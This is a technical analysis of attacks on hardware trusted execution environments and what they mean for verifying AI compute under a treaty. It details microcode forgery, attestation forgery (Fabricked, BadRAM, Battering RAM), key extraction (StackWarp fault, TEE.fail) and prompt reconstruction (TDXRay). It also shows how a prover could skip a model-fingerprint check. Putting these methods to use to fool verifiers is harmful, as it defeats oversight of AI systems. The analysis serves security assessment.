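In September 2024, Google's researchers told AMD that they could make its processors accept forged microcode. The flaw, CVE-2024-56161, was in the check meant to block unauthorised updates. According to Google's advisory, as reproduced by Openwall (2025), the researchers created working forged patches for Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. The attack requires administrator rights on the host, which a prover has, but not physical access.

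*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation of the flaw. The processor compares short fingerprints of AMD's public key and of the patch with the values it expects. This is safe only if nobody can find a second input with the same fingerprint. AMD computed the fingerprints with CMAC, a function designed to authenticate messages between parties that share a key. Anyone who knows the key can build different inputs that give the same result. Every processor in the family had to contain that key, so extracting it from one chip would have compromised the rest. The key AMD used was already public as an example in an American standard, and AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4.

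AMD repaired the error with new firmware, although it says the error is in the processor's read-only patch loader, which ought to make it permanent. The firmware runs on the chip's secure processor, which starts before the main cores. It ensures the chip has a corrected checking routine, with a secure hash function, before those cores can try to load a forged patch. AMD also raised the version numbers so that a confidential virtual machine can confirm the repair from its attestation report. On the EPYC 7003 series, for example, the SNP version must be at least 24.

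The repair still took time. Google disclosed the flaw on 3 February 2025, 131 days after reporting it and 46 days after AMD had given customers the fix. Asus had briefly mentioned the fix on a download page in January, before the planned disclosure. In April AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors, and the matching server fix was due that month. Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* warns that updating the operating system's package does not repair the signature check and that a BIOS update from the manufacturer is needed.

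An attestation report can show that a server has the repair now, but not whether someone loaded forged microcode before the repair was installed. Because the forged microcode is lost when the power goes off, an inspector would probably find no trace of it.

### When the flaw came first

Intel's management engine starts early and checks the firmware of several other parts of the chipset. A hardware gate controls which of those parts can access the engine's memory. On many older chipsets, the gate is open when the engine comes out of reset, and the boot code takes several hundred microseconds to close it. During that time, another component can read or alter the engine's memory. Intel acknowledges in a white paper that an attacker might use this vulnerability, CVE-2019-0090, to take control of the boot code and obtain the chipset key and attestation keys.

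Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* claims that no firmware update can fix the flaw and that the theft of a key cannot be detected. The company suggests considering newer processors. Intel agrees that the boot code on the older chips has no patching mechanism, but says its latest firmware protects against known attacks, for example by cutting off the other components before the engine resets. Both can be right, because the flaw remains but the firmware blocks the known ways of reaching it.

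The protection from a firmware update fails if someone with physical access reinstalls the old firmware. A hardware feature called anti-rollback prevents this, but Intel's list of eight older platforms shows four without it, including at least one that Intel uses in servers. Intel's newer chips block the reinstallation by default, which solved the problem for people who bought those chips.

The case is limited as evidence about TEEs because Positive Technologies demonstrated the attack on a machine whose manufacturer had not completed the final lock-down steps, and Intel says SGX itself is unaffected apart from a clock and a counter on client machines. It is still useful as a comparison with AMD. AMD's faulty code was also read-only, but a processor without the flaw ran before it and could intervene. On Intel's older chipsets, the faulty code was part of the first stage of the engine's own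 start-up, and the firmware that works around it can only prepare for the next reset.

### Four outcomes

AMD's microcode flaw counts as repaired because the new check does what the old one was meant to do, and a verifier can tell remotely which machines have it. The fix is less convenient for some customers, who can no longer load microcode into a running machine after certain server updates, according to AMD's bulletin.

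Other repairs slow the machine down. Some clear the processor's buffers whenever a program leaves an enclave, and others make cores wait for one another. Developers may also have to insert barrier instructions, which stop the processor from executing later instructions before it knows whether they are needed. These delays could be fairly easy to accept under a treaty, because a slower server can still produce an accurate report.

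Sometimes a vendor disables a feature instead of trying to protect it. Several attacks on SGX need hyper-threading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions at once, so the full defence requires turning it off. Plundervolt, an attack from 2019, used a software control to lower the processor's voltage until calculations went wrong, and Intel disabled the control in microcode. That stopped remote attackers from using it, but a later attack called VoltPillager produced similar errors through the voltage connection on the motherboard, which the machine's owner can reach. Van Schaik and colleagues list VoltPillager as outside SGX's threat model, with no update.

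Fixing the remaining flaws requires new silicon. In older AMD processors, a hypervisor can infer patterns in a virtual machine's data by watching its encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues say that current processors can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, but older ones remain exposed. Stolen fuse keys also cannot be replaced without new hardware. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 a researcher extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a line of Intel processors, and calls the problem unpatchable because the key is in the fuses. Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, which discusses a claimed theft of SGX fuse keys, explains that a verifier can instead reject every report from the affected processors and let their owners move to others.

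Buying a newer chip does not always help. StackWarp, a flaw disclosed in January 2026, lets a hypervisor interfere with SEV-SNP virtual machines. According to Unmitigated Risk, it affects every generation of AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

### When the prover installs the updates

All this assumes that the owner wants the repair, but a prover may prefer to keep the flaw. If it refuses to update, the verifier can see the old version number in the attestation report once the vendor has raised the minimum, and the treaty can set a deadline. That deadline is hard to choose, because 52 days would give a cheater almost two months with a published flaw, while a week might disqualify honest operators whose server maker had not finished testing. The problem is worse for old equipment. In its advisory on the boot-code flaw, Intel planned no new releases for management engine versions it no longer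 supported, so their owners had nothing to install.

A prover could take a server offline, reinstall a vulnerable firmware version, extract the root secret, then restore the update and sign reports as a fully patched machine. Leaving the old firmware in place would be easier to detect, because the server's reports would carry the old version number. The attack requires a chip that accepts the old firmware and a flaw that exposes the root secret, and there are documented examples of each. In guidance from 2020, Intel called firmware downgrade by physical attack a known issue on older versions and told end users to keep possession of their machines, but in a treaty the end user is the prover, the party that might carry out the attack.

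A prover could also store encrypted data and wait for the next flaw. If the verifier had sent secret tests to the prover's machines, a key stolen a year later might decrypt the recorded traffic or saved files, much as the Secret Network's seed decrypted its old transactions. The verifier can limit the damage by changing keys often and using a different key for each job, which is close to what van Schaik and colleagues advise developers to do.

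Strict update rules would also force the verifier to accept new vendor code repeatedly, often at short notice. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-56161* says the company has little or no visibility into the binary files chip makers give it to distribute. A verifier that already distrusted a foreign vendor would have to choose between a version with a published vulnerability and a new one it could not read.

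## Attacks by software alone, and how long their fixes held

A verifier could tolerate frequent vendor updates if each one left fewer flaws to find. Attacks that require control of the host's software but no physical tools are the best test of this, because vendors take responsibility for many of them and try to fix them. These attacks also take a prover the least effort per server, because it can copy a program that works on one server to ten thousand.

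### The early record

SGX has the longest history of these attacks. Fast processors start on later instructions before they finish checking earlier ones and discard the results if a check fails, but the discarded work leaves traces in the caches. Foreshadow, published in 2018, used those traces to reconstruct enclave data, including a key that signs attestation reports. Intel released microcode that empties the fastest cache when a program leaves an enclave, and changed the circuits in later chips. Plundervolt, the voltage attack of 2019, caused errors inside enclaves that revealed encryption keys. Intel stopped it by disabling the voltage control.

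In the simpler ÆPIC Leak (2022), reading certain registers of the processor's interrupt controller returned old data, some from enclaves. It was among the flaws behind the break-in at the Secret Network, and Intel's microcode now clears the old data. In Downfall (2023), an instruction that gathers scattered values from memory leaked data that another program had left in a buffer inside the same core. Intel blocked this in microcode too, and said the fix could slow some workloads by up to half.

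Each fix stopped the attack that prompted it. But Foreshadow, ÆPIC Leak and Downfall all read enclave data from caches or buffers shared with other software, and five years of fixes had not ended that sharing. Confidential virtual machines still share these parts of the processor with the hypervisor.

### A defence that helped the attacker

A hypervisor decides when a virtual machine runs, so it can interrupt the machine after every instruction, a technique called single-stepping. Single-stepping reveals no data directly, but it lets the attacker check after each instruction which parts of the cache the machine has just used. This shows the machine's activity in much more detail than checking after thousands of instructions.

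Intel had expected single-stepping attacks, so its TDX module, which manages protected virtual machines, checked for interruptions that came too quickly. TDXdown, an attack from 2024, got past this check by slowing the processor down so that one instruction took as long as many normally would. Intel then improved the defence in version 1.5.06 of the module, which stopped all known single-stepping attacks, according to *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025).

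The improvement did not last. In TDXploit, the attacker starts its own protected virtual machine and uses it to work out the internal state of Intel's defence. The attacker can then predict, and even steer, what the defence does to the victim. Rauscher and colleagues single-stepped a protected machine with over 99.99 per cent accuracy, which was higher than without the defence. Each step takes 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour. That is too slow for watching a large AI model compute, but fast enough for the short stretches of code that handle a key. The researchers tried the attack on the signing code in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

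They also found that the instruction for removing an item from the cache works on protected memory. Its running time depends on whether the item was cached, so an attacker can check whether any location in the virtual machine's memory is in the cache. With this method they recovered a complete AES key by observing 8,986 encryptions. By combining it with single-stepping, they recovered the secret behind one-time login codes in a single run.

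Some of this damage is avoidable, because the AES program looked up values in a table at positions that depend on the key, which cryptographers have long advised against. But better code would not restore the defence, and Rauscher and colleagues conclude that TDX needs further protection against single-stepping and side channels.

### From stale data to a moved pointer

CacheWarp, which researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany developed against AMD's processors, changes what a confidential virtual machine does, whereas TDXploit only lets the attacker watch. A processor holds recent changes in its caches before writing them to memory. In CacheWarp, the hypervisor interrupts the virtual machine and discards selected changes, so the machine continues with old values. SEV-SNP's table of page owners does not prevent this, because the hypervisor never writes to a page it does not own.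 AMD fixed the flaw on Zen 3 processors with microcode, and Zen 4 processors do not have it.

Researchers from the same institute then looked for other vulnerabilities. They flipped bits in a processor's control registers from one half of a core while a confidential virtual machine ran test programs on the other half, and recorded any wrong results. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) describes what they found.

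A running program keeps temporary values and return addresses in a region of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks its top. AMD's cores have a circuit called the stack engine that saves time by tracking small changes to this pointer. An undocumented control bit turns the circuit on or off. If the hypervisor flips the bit on one thread of a core while a confidential virtual machine runs on the other, the virtual machine's stack pointer shifts by a distance the attacker chooses, up to 640 bytes at once. The attacker must therefore control the hypervisor, and hyper-threading must be on. The attack worked on fully patched Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips.

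One of the demonstrations recovered an RSA-2048 private key, the kind a server uses to sign messages. RSA relies on a public number N that is the product of two secret primes, p and q. To save time, many programs compute a signature separately for p and for q and then combine the halves. Let S be the correct signature of a message and Ŝ a signature of the same message in which only the half for p went wrong. Both are still correct for q, so their difference is a multiple of q but not of p, and

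q = gcd(S − Ŝ, N)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Dividing N by q gives p, and with both primes anyone can work out the private key. A single faulty signature is enough. Of 100 attempts, 49 produced a usable one. The others crashed the signing program or had no effect, and since neither the virtual machine nor the host ever crashed, an attacker could simply try again. An attempt took less than a tenth of a second.

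A login bypass by Zhang and colleagues is more worrying for treaty verification. In seven of ten attempts, they logged in to a protected machine without its password by making the password-checking routine return early, with a value that the rest of the program treated as success. An inference program that compares a model's fingerprint with the approved list contains a similar check, which a prover could presumably skip in much the same way. The launch measurement would still be correct, because the right program did start.

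AMD rated StackWarp medium severity, scoring it 4.6 out of 10, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. The researchers reported it on 24 March 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives 30 June, 98 days later, as the date of the first fixes for the company's newest server chips. It also lists the microcode versions that a verifier should look for in an attestation report. Fixes for embedded versions of the chips began arriving in October.

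Zhang and colleagues thought a microcode fix would be easy because AMD had done something similar before. AMD fixed CacheWarp by stopping software from changing one control bit, and they recommended blocking the StackWarp bit too. This kind of fix does not slow the processor, but it blocks one bit at a time, and outsiders do not know how many undocumented control bits remain. A more general defence would be to keep the core's other hardware thread idle whenever a confidential virtual machine runs. AMD offers this as an option and records it in the attestation report, although the standard Linux hypervisor did not support it when the researchers wanted to test it. A treaty could require that option, or forbid hyper-threading at monitored sites, but either would make the machines slower.

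The researchers also ran their search on an Intel server with TDX. They caused many crashes but found no unexpected effect on the protected machine. The search covered only one server and one type of flaw, but it suggests that not every processor has the mistakes AMD made.

### What the cleanup missed

Virtual machines also leave data behind in the processor. On 8 July 2025, AMD disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of flaws that leak such data through the timing of instructions. The fixes relied partly on clearing the data before other software could access it. Sixteen months later, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published SKYFALL (CVE-2026-40671), which exploits the places the fixes did not clear.

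The underlying weakness is in how the processor looks up data in its fastest cache. The data can be in one of several slots, and checking all of them takes time, so the processor guesses the slot from a short hash of the address and does the full check afterwards. Different addresses can have the same hash. The earlier attacks used hashes of virtual addresses, the kind that ordinary programs work with. According to *SKYFALL*, the researchers' own account, the processor also hashes physical addresses and addresses that exist only inside the chip. An attacker can pick an address of its own whose hash matches that of protected data, and read the data before the full check is complete.

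A malicious hypervisor can attack a confidential virtual machine by deliberately making it fail to start. The processor loads part of the machine's saved state into the cache before the failure, then skips the usual cleanup. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way. To get the key, they altered the virtual machine so that it paused at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could stop it there by single-stepping.

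SKYFALL also exposed decrypted microcode patches and memory reserved for the most privileged firmware. A prover that can read a patch may be able to work out from its changes which flaw it repairs. Independent reviewers would also benefit from seeing this code, but a verifier would not want to depend on an attack to get it.

AMD's new microcode is dated 12 August 2026, 400 days after the company disclosed the Transient Scheduler Attacks. AMD planned to send the matching platform firmware to server makers in November, the month SKYFALL became public. Like StackWarp, SKYFALL needs control of the hypervisor, but it exploits a leak that AMD had already tried to close, while StackWarp targeted a part of the processor that earlier attacks had not.

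### A table that was never filled in

Unlike the attacks described so far, which target a confidential virtual machine while it is running, Fabricked (CVE-2025-54510) targets the processor's setup beforehand and directly affects the signed report.

SEV-SNP's protection depends on the table of page owners. When SEV-SNP starts, the secure processor fills in this table by sending the entries to memory over AMD's Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of the chip. Motherboard firmware sets some of the routes on this network, because only the board's maker knows what is plugged in where. AMD treats this firmware as hostile, so the firmware is supposed to send the secure processor a request to lock the routes once it has set them.

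In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the firmware on a test server so that it skipped the request to lock memory routing. They could then redirect the secure processor's entries for the memory-ownership table to a device address, where they were lost. The table stayed as the hypervisor had left it, but SEV-SNP still reported a successful start. The attack needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard firmware, but no physical access.

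Once they controlled the table, the researchers accessed protected memory through SEV-SNP's debug mode, which lets the hypervisor ask the secure processor to decrypt a virtual machine's data. A customer would refuse a machine with debugging switched on at launch, so they switched it on after attestation. Because the setting is encrypted, they could only overwrite it with scrambled data, which had an even chance of turning debugging on. They repeated this until it worked, which took an average of 1.97 tries and less than two milliseconds in 1,006 experiments.

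The other demonstration forged attestation. The researchers started an approved virtual machine and copied its encrypted launch measurement over that of a different one. The secure processor then signed a report that the approved software was running. This worked every time. Under a treaty, a prover could run any program and still send the verifier a report with a genuine AMD signature.

Schlüter and colleagues reported the attack to AMD on 3 August 2025. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* lists fixes from 26 November, 115 days later, to 15 December, with a new minimum firmware version for each series of server chips. The researchers had tested only Zen 5, but Tom's Hardware notes that AMD's updates also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4. The missing lock was a firmware error. The network also applies its device routes to the secure processor's memory traffic first, and the researchers could not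 tell whether this was a hardware mistake or intended. In either case, the attack fails if the routes are properly locked and the secure processor checks them again afterwards.

In November 2026 some of the same researchers published Mior, which also leaves part of the table unfilled, this time by sending the entries to a graphics card's memory. They believe the secure processor reads the entries back to check them, and the card could return the expected values. The Hacker News reports that reading and writing a protected machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts, and that the team could also fake attestation reports. Mior requires the same control over hypervisor and firmware as Fabricked, plus a suitable device, and AI servers contain many of these. The team says Mior is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked and to its fix.

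Four flaws connected with setting up this table have become public in little over a year. RMPocalypse, an earlier attack made public in October 2025, also corrupted the table during start-up. In February 2026, AMD (2026) listed another flaw, missing checks connected with preparing the table, and gave it a severity score of only 1.8.

Intel's apparent lack of such problems is hard to interpret. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how TDX checks the routes, but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. Google's Project Zero considered hostile motherboard firmware in its review of TDX and found no weakness, but complained of the same secrecy. AMD publishes much of its firmware's source code, which helped the researchers find Fabricked. A verifier comparing the two companies by their published flaws could therefore penalise the more open one.

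Inspectors could help prevent this type of attack by checking on site that the motherboard accepts only firmware signed by its maker, as some motherboards do. SEV-SNP does not check for this, and the attestation report does not show it. The protection would still fail if the board's maker worked with the prover.

### Leaks outside the threat model

The attacks on AMD described above led to repairs, but for many side channels the vendor says it never promised that the product would prevent them.

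TDXRay (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) is the example closest to AI. Before a language model can process a prompt, a program on the main processor has to split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and look up a number for each. TDXRay showed that the lookup accesses different places in memory for different tokens. The hypervisor can temporarily block pages of a TDX virtual machine's memory to see which page the machine tries to access next, then use timing and other signals from the cache to narrow the location down to a 64-byte block. Because the program's lookup method is public, the attacker can match the pattern of accesses to tokens and reconstruct the prompt. The researchers did this with two open models, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3.

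The attack required only control of the host's software, and all three generations of Intel server processors tested were vulnerable. Confidential computing on the GPU does not prevent the attack, because tokenisation happens before the GPU receives anything. A prover could use the attack to read secret questions about biological weapons that a verifier sent to a model in the prover's data centre.

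Hornetz and colleagues reported the attack in November 2025 to Intel and several companies that use confidential computing for AI, including Apple, Google and OpenAI. The researchers say Intel's threat model explicitly excludes side channels of this type, so no fix is coming from Intel, but developers can protect themselves. The team wrote a version of the lookup whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text is. It covers Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and they report that the slowdown is acceptable. For the longer term, they propose that Intel change how its caches label protected data, which would require new chips. The software fix only covers tokenisation, so the two states would have to check every other program that handled the secret tests for similar leaks.

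AMD takes a similar position. Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues (2025), in *CounterSEVeillance*, used performance counters, which record events inside the processor, to find out which way a protected program branched and learn properties of the numbers it handled. Another group measured virtual machines' use of cache space and memory bandwidth through features meant to share these resources fairly. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* places all the techniques in that group's paper outside the threat model. An attack called PowerHooK extracted parts of AES keys from a processor's power readings, and AMD described it as another way to exploit known vulnerabilities.

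A count of repaired vulnerabilities therefore leaves out leaks that the vendor has chosen to live with.

### Who learns of a flaw first

AMD began releasing fixes for each of the four recent attacks on its processors months before the public knew about the flaw. This timing matters more for a treaty than for a cloud customer.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | AMD's first fix | Public disclosure |
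|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | Hypervisor, with hyper-threading on | 30 June 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and motherboard firmware | 26 November 2025 | April 2026 |
| SKYFALL | Hypervisor | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Mior | Hypervisor, motherboard firmware and a device such as a graphics card | 12 August 2026 | November 2026 |

Delaying publication of a flaw is normally good practice, because it gives owners time to install an update before criminals hear about it. Schlüter and colleagues point out that this works badly for confidential computing, because the cloud company has to be told first and is also the possible attacker. A prover that runs a large data centre would be in the same position. For StackWarp, it could have had the repaired code 199 days before the verifier learned why the repair was needed. Its engineers might have found the flaw by comparing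 the old and new versions, tested it on a spare server, and used it on machines they had not yet updated. The verifier would have had no published reason to reject those machines.

The states could require vendors to tell both of them about flaws at the same time. But a rival's intelligence service would then get early notice of flaws in chips that banks and ministries also use, so an American company or its government might well refuse.

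Early notice also covers only the last part of the time that a flaw exists. The fault behind StackWarp was already in AMD's first Zen processors in 2017, and it affects server chips as far back as the EPYC 7003 series, the first to offer SEV-SNP. Every attestation report from those servers had been open to doubt since they went on sale, a much longer period than the 98 days AMD took to fix the flaw. A university group found it by working through control bits on commercial machines, and an intelligence agency that found it the same way would have had no reason to tell AMD.

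### Whether the repairs add up

One optimistic reading is that this is the ordinary history of a young technology. CacheWarp does not work on newer processors. AMD fixed StackWarp and Fabricked within four months of hearing about them and gave verifiers version numbers to check. The company also finds some flaws before outsiders do. *Security Advisories for AMD-SB-3029*, a November 2025 notice from the server maker Thomas-Krenn, describes an internally reported microcode bug that let confidential virtual machines reuse another machine's stored address translations.

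These fixes arguably leave the cause in place, because the hypervisor still shares caches, cores and power readings with the virtual machine it is supposed to be locked out of. Researchers keep finding new ways to exploit these shared resources. Intel's improved defence against single-stepping gave attackers more control than they had before, and AMD's fix for the Transient Scheduler Attacks did not protect the data that SKYFALL reads.

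Each has a point, because they address different kinds of flaw. Fabricked and Mior were possible because the secure processor lacked certain checks, which AMD can add. The start-up process is also limited in size, so people could in principle review all of it. But a patch can only make side-channel attacks harder, because as long as host and guest use the same cache, one can learn something from the other's use of it.

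This division is somewhat encouraging for a verifier, which mainly needs to know whether the report is true. Zhang and colleagues note that cache attacks and attacks that rely on seeing encrypted memory affect only confidentiality, and that software inside the virtual machine can defend against them. The attacks that altered a machine's behaviour or its report were mostly repairable. But StackWarp, which came from a shared core, let the attacker change what a program did. A leak can also allow forgery if it exposes the key the attested program uses to sign its log.

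Counting vulnerabilities will not show who is right. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software. Some fixes were still pending or unavailable. The figure covers all kinds of products, and a rise could mean worse products or a more thorough search.

Tracking individual parts would be more useful. Several years without another flaw in setting up the table of page owners would support the optimist, provided the same research groups were still looking. So would attacks that needed rarer conditions and leaked less, or a growing share of flaws that vendors found themselves. Further attacks through the same caches and shared cores, on chips designed after the earlier attacks became public, would support the pessimist.

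The record on individual parts is short and so far poor, with four flaws in one table in little over a year and two failed defences against single-stepping in TDX. Processors take years to design, so those now on sale cannot reflect what their makers learned from the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Later generations may do much better, but a treaty signed soon would have to rely on current chips.

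## Attacks on encrypted memory by whoever holds the machine

Attackers who control only a server's software can read only the data that the processor exposes to software. The server's owner can also open the case and reach the memory modules, which hold most of the data the machine is working on. A TEE encrypts the data it sends there. This encryption protects a stolen module much better than a running machine whose owner watches or changes the memory traffic, although Wilke (2025), in a thesis on the security of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, presents it as the part of the design that prevents physical attacks. Since 2024, researchers have both watched and changed this traffic with equipment that costs about as much as a laptop, or less.

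### Same data, same ciphertext

Current server TEEs encrypt memory in small blocks, typically of 16 bytes. In simplified form,

ciphertext = E( key, address, data )

where E is a fixed function. Intel uses a method called AES-XTS, and AMD uses a close relative. The address makes equal data in two places look different, but nothing else varies. The encryption is therefore deterministic, and a program that writes the same data to the same address twice under one key sends the same ciphertext to memory both times.

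In a toy example, a program processes a secret number two bits at a time and writes each pair, which has only four possible values, to the same address. An observer on the memory wires has already watched the program process a number he knew and recorded the ciphertext, shortened here to two characters, that each pair produced.

| Data | Ciphertext at this address |
|---|---|
| 00 | 7C |
| 01 | E1 |
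| 10 | 3A |
| 11 | 95 |

The program now handles the secret number, and the observer sees 3A, 7C, 95, E1. He can tell from this that the secret begins 10 00 11 01, without breaking the cipher or learning the key.

Such a dictionary works only when a block has few possible values. For a block holding a random 128-bit number, it would need 2^128 entries. But programs write predictable things to memory all the time, such as zeros, yes-or-no flags and entries copied from a short table. Even without a dictionary, an observer who sees a ciphertext reappear knows that an earlier value has come back. Disk encryption often uses AES-XTS too, but the weakness matters less there because someone who steals a disk usually sees one snapshot, not every write.

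### An old block put back

Server TEEs also lack freshness, the guarantee that memory returns the latest value written rather than an older, validly encrypted one. Suppose a monitoring program keeps a running total of the computation a data centre has used this month. At noon the total is 100 units, its encrypted block in memory is 4F, and the prover copies that block. By evening the total is 250 and the block is B2. Without knowing the key, the prover overwrites B2 with 4F. The processor decrypts the old block without raising an error, and the program continues from 100, so 150 units of computation are missing from the record.

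Asad and colleagues call this replay and describe two related tricks. In remapping, the hypervisor points one of the virtual machine's addresses at a different page of physical memory. In aliasing, it makes two addresses lead to the same page, so that a write to one changes the other. Earlier versions of AMD's technology had no defence against any of the three. SEV-SNP's table of page owners stops a hypervisor from carrying them out in software, but the processor checks that table before a request leaves the chip, so the check can't catch an old block returned by the wires or the memory module.

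Intel once sold desktop and laptop processors whose version of SGX handled both problems. It varied an input to the encryption on every write, so that writing the same data again produced different ciphertext, and it also protected against replay. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the server version gave up these protections to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to one terabyte. Sakurai (2026) adds in *TEE Anchor* that Intel has discontinued the desktop version, partly for performance reasons.

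### What a hypervisor could learn from ciphertext

The first people to exploit the repetition did so from the hypervisor, without access to the wires. On AMD's processors, a hypervisor could repeatedly read the ciphertext of a virtual machine's memory, though it could not decrypt it. CipherLeaks, published in 2021, targeted the area where the processor saves a virtual machine's registers whenever the hypervisor takes over. Because this area stays at the same address, the hypervisor could detect which register had changed and when an old value returned. The researchers used this to recover private keys from OpenSSL.

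The attack worked even though the OpenSSL code was constant-time, which programmers regard as the standard defence against side channels. Constant-time code takes the same time and touches the same addresses whatever the key is, but the data this code wrote still depended on the key, and deterministic encryption let the hypervisor recognise that data.

AMD changed how the processor saves registers. In 2022 some of the same researchers showed that the rest of a virtual machine's memory leaked in the same way, and AMD published advice for developers. Its Zen 5 server chips then introduced ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a protected machine's ciphertext. This closes the channel to attackers who rely on software alone, without changes to the programs inside the machine. The encryption is still deterministic, so anyone who can see the ciphertext by another route can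 exploit it as the hypervisor could in 2021.

### A false label on a memory module

Each memory module has a small chip that records the module's capacity, and the processor reads this chip when the machine starts. BadRAM, an attack from December 2024, changes the record so that the module appears twice as large as it is. Each extra address leads to a block of memory that already has an address. SEV-SNP's table protects only one of the two addresses, so the hypervisor can use the other to access the block.

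The BadRAM researchers could read, overwrite and restore encrypted memory on SEV-SNP. They made a modified virtual machine pass attestation by restoring the encrypted launch measurement of an approved one. *Rogue Memory*, their own account of the attack, puts the equipment cost at less than $10. MemBuster, an earlier attack that monitored memory traffic, needed about $170,000 of equipment.

The server version of SGX and TDX withstood BadRAM because Intel's start-up code tests whether two addresses lead to the same memory. AMD has since added a similar test to its firmware. This fix worked because BadRAM's false label is already in place when the test runs at start-up.

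Later work removed the need to open the case. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* (2026) describes an attack by researchers at Birmingham and Durham universities in which a script rewrites the same chip on several lines of consumer memory. The makers of those modules had left out write protection, contrary to guidance from JEDEC, the body that sets memory standards. The researchers used the attack against Windows security features and did not target server TEEs. They estimate that the affected product lines make up more than half of the market for high-performance consumer memory, so a data centre's owner could easily find such modules. A start-up test for aliases should still catch this version, because the test can detect the false capacity.

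### Two attacks on DDR4

In autumn 2025, two groups published attacks that used interposers on the memory wires. Both attacks worked on DDR4, the older of the two memory standards now common in servers.

Battering RAM, the cheaper of the two, uses an interposer that costs about $50. It passes the start-up test because it leaves all signals unchanged while the machine starts. The attacker then switches it to redirect protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, summarises the results. On SGX, the researchers captured ciphertext from a trusted enclave, fed it to their own enclave, and read the plaintext. This worked because server SGX encrypts every enclave on a machine under the same key. On SEV-SNP, they recorded the encrypted launch measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while starting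 a virtual machine with a backdoor. AMD's secure processor then attested the backdoored machine as genuine.

WireTap is a passive interposer that costs about $1,000. It builds a dictionary of ciphertexts, much as in the toy example, and its designers used it to extract an SGX attestation key. An attacker with such a key can forge reports even after removing the interposer.

Keysight noted that neither attack applied directly to DDR5 memory or to TDX, so for a few weeks a verifier could have hoped to solve the problem by specifying newer servers.

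### How TEE.fail took Intel's key

TEE.fail showed in October 2025 that a DDR5 memory bus can be tapped for under $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Earlier work had put the price of the equipment at around $170,000. Chuang and colleagues recorded the digital signals with an outdated logic analyser that could follow only one of at least 16 memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also had to empty the processor's caches repeatedly, because data that stay inside the chip do not cross the bus. These steps require control of the host's software, which a prover already has.

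Their main target was the key at the base of Intel's attestation. Both SGX and TDX attestation reports depend on the Provisioning Certification Enclave, which holds a key that Intel has certified for the machine it runs on. The enclave uses this key to certify the keys that sign the reports.

Each time the enclave signs something, it chooses a fresh secret number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the program prepares a table of 2^w multiples of the point and works through k in slices of w bits, looking up the entry for each slice. If w were 4, the table would have 16 entries, and a 256-bit k would take 64 lookups. The researchers compiled a dictionary of the ciphertexts that stand for the entries, matched each lookup against it, and so read off k slice by slice. A signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, and anyone who knows k can work out the private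 key d from them:

d = (s · k − h) / r (mod n)

where h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant of the curve. One signing operation was enough.

The machine had the status UpToDate, meaning Intel considered it fully patched. The researchers used the machine's key to certify their own attestation keys, then signed SGX and TDX reports for programs running outside any TEE. The forged reports also helped them pass attestation for an unprotected GPU workload.

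Moving the attestation key somewhere safer would not have stopped all of the researchers' attacks. They also attacked Secret Network, the blockchain whose seed some of them had helped extract in 2022. This time, without using the attestation key, they took a private key directly from the network's enclave, which gave them the master key shared by all its machines.

AMD's attestation key is slightly better protected. Sakurai points out that SGX and TDX hold attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can read their ciphertext. SEV-SNP's reports come from the secure processor on the chip, and TEE.fail did not extract that processor's key. But Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from constant-time OpenSSL code inside a protected virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor, even with ciphertext hiding in use. That feature hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone reading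 the memory bus. A prover who stole such a signing key could sign a false log of jobs while the attestation report stayed genuine.

### Writes that never arrive

TEE.fail could observe DDR5 traffic but not alter it, and DDR5's new command format made Battering RAM's method of redirecting addresses impractical. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an interposer could still interfere with DDR5 by dropping chosen writes to memory.

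DDRop takes advantage of how memory modules handle errors. A module that receives a damaged command discards it and raises an alert. DDRop's board damages a write command and suppresses the alert, so the processor carries on as though the write had succeeded. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly. In the running-total example, the prover would no longer need to copy the noon block and put it back, because the evening total would never have replaced it.

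To take control of a machine this way, the researchers targeted page tables, which translate the addresses a virtual machine uses into physical ones. The TDX module manages these tables because the hypervisor is not trusted with them, and it keeps them in memory, encrypted under the virtual machine's key. When a virtual machine needs more room for its tables, the hypervisor supplies a page of memory and the module overwrites it with empty entries.

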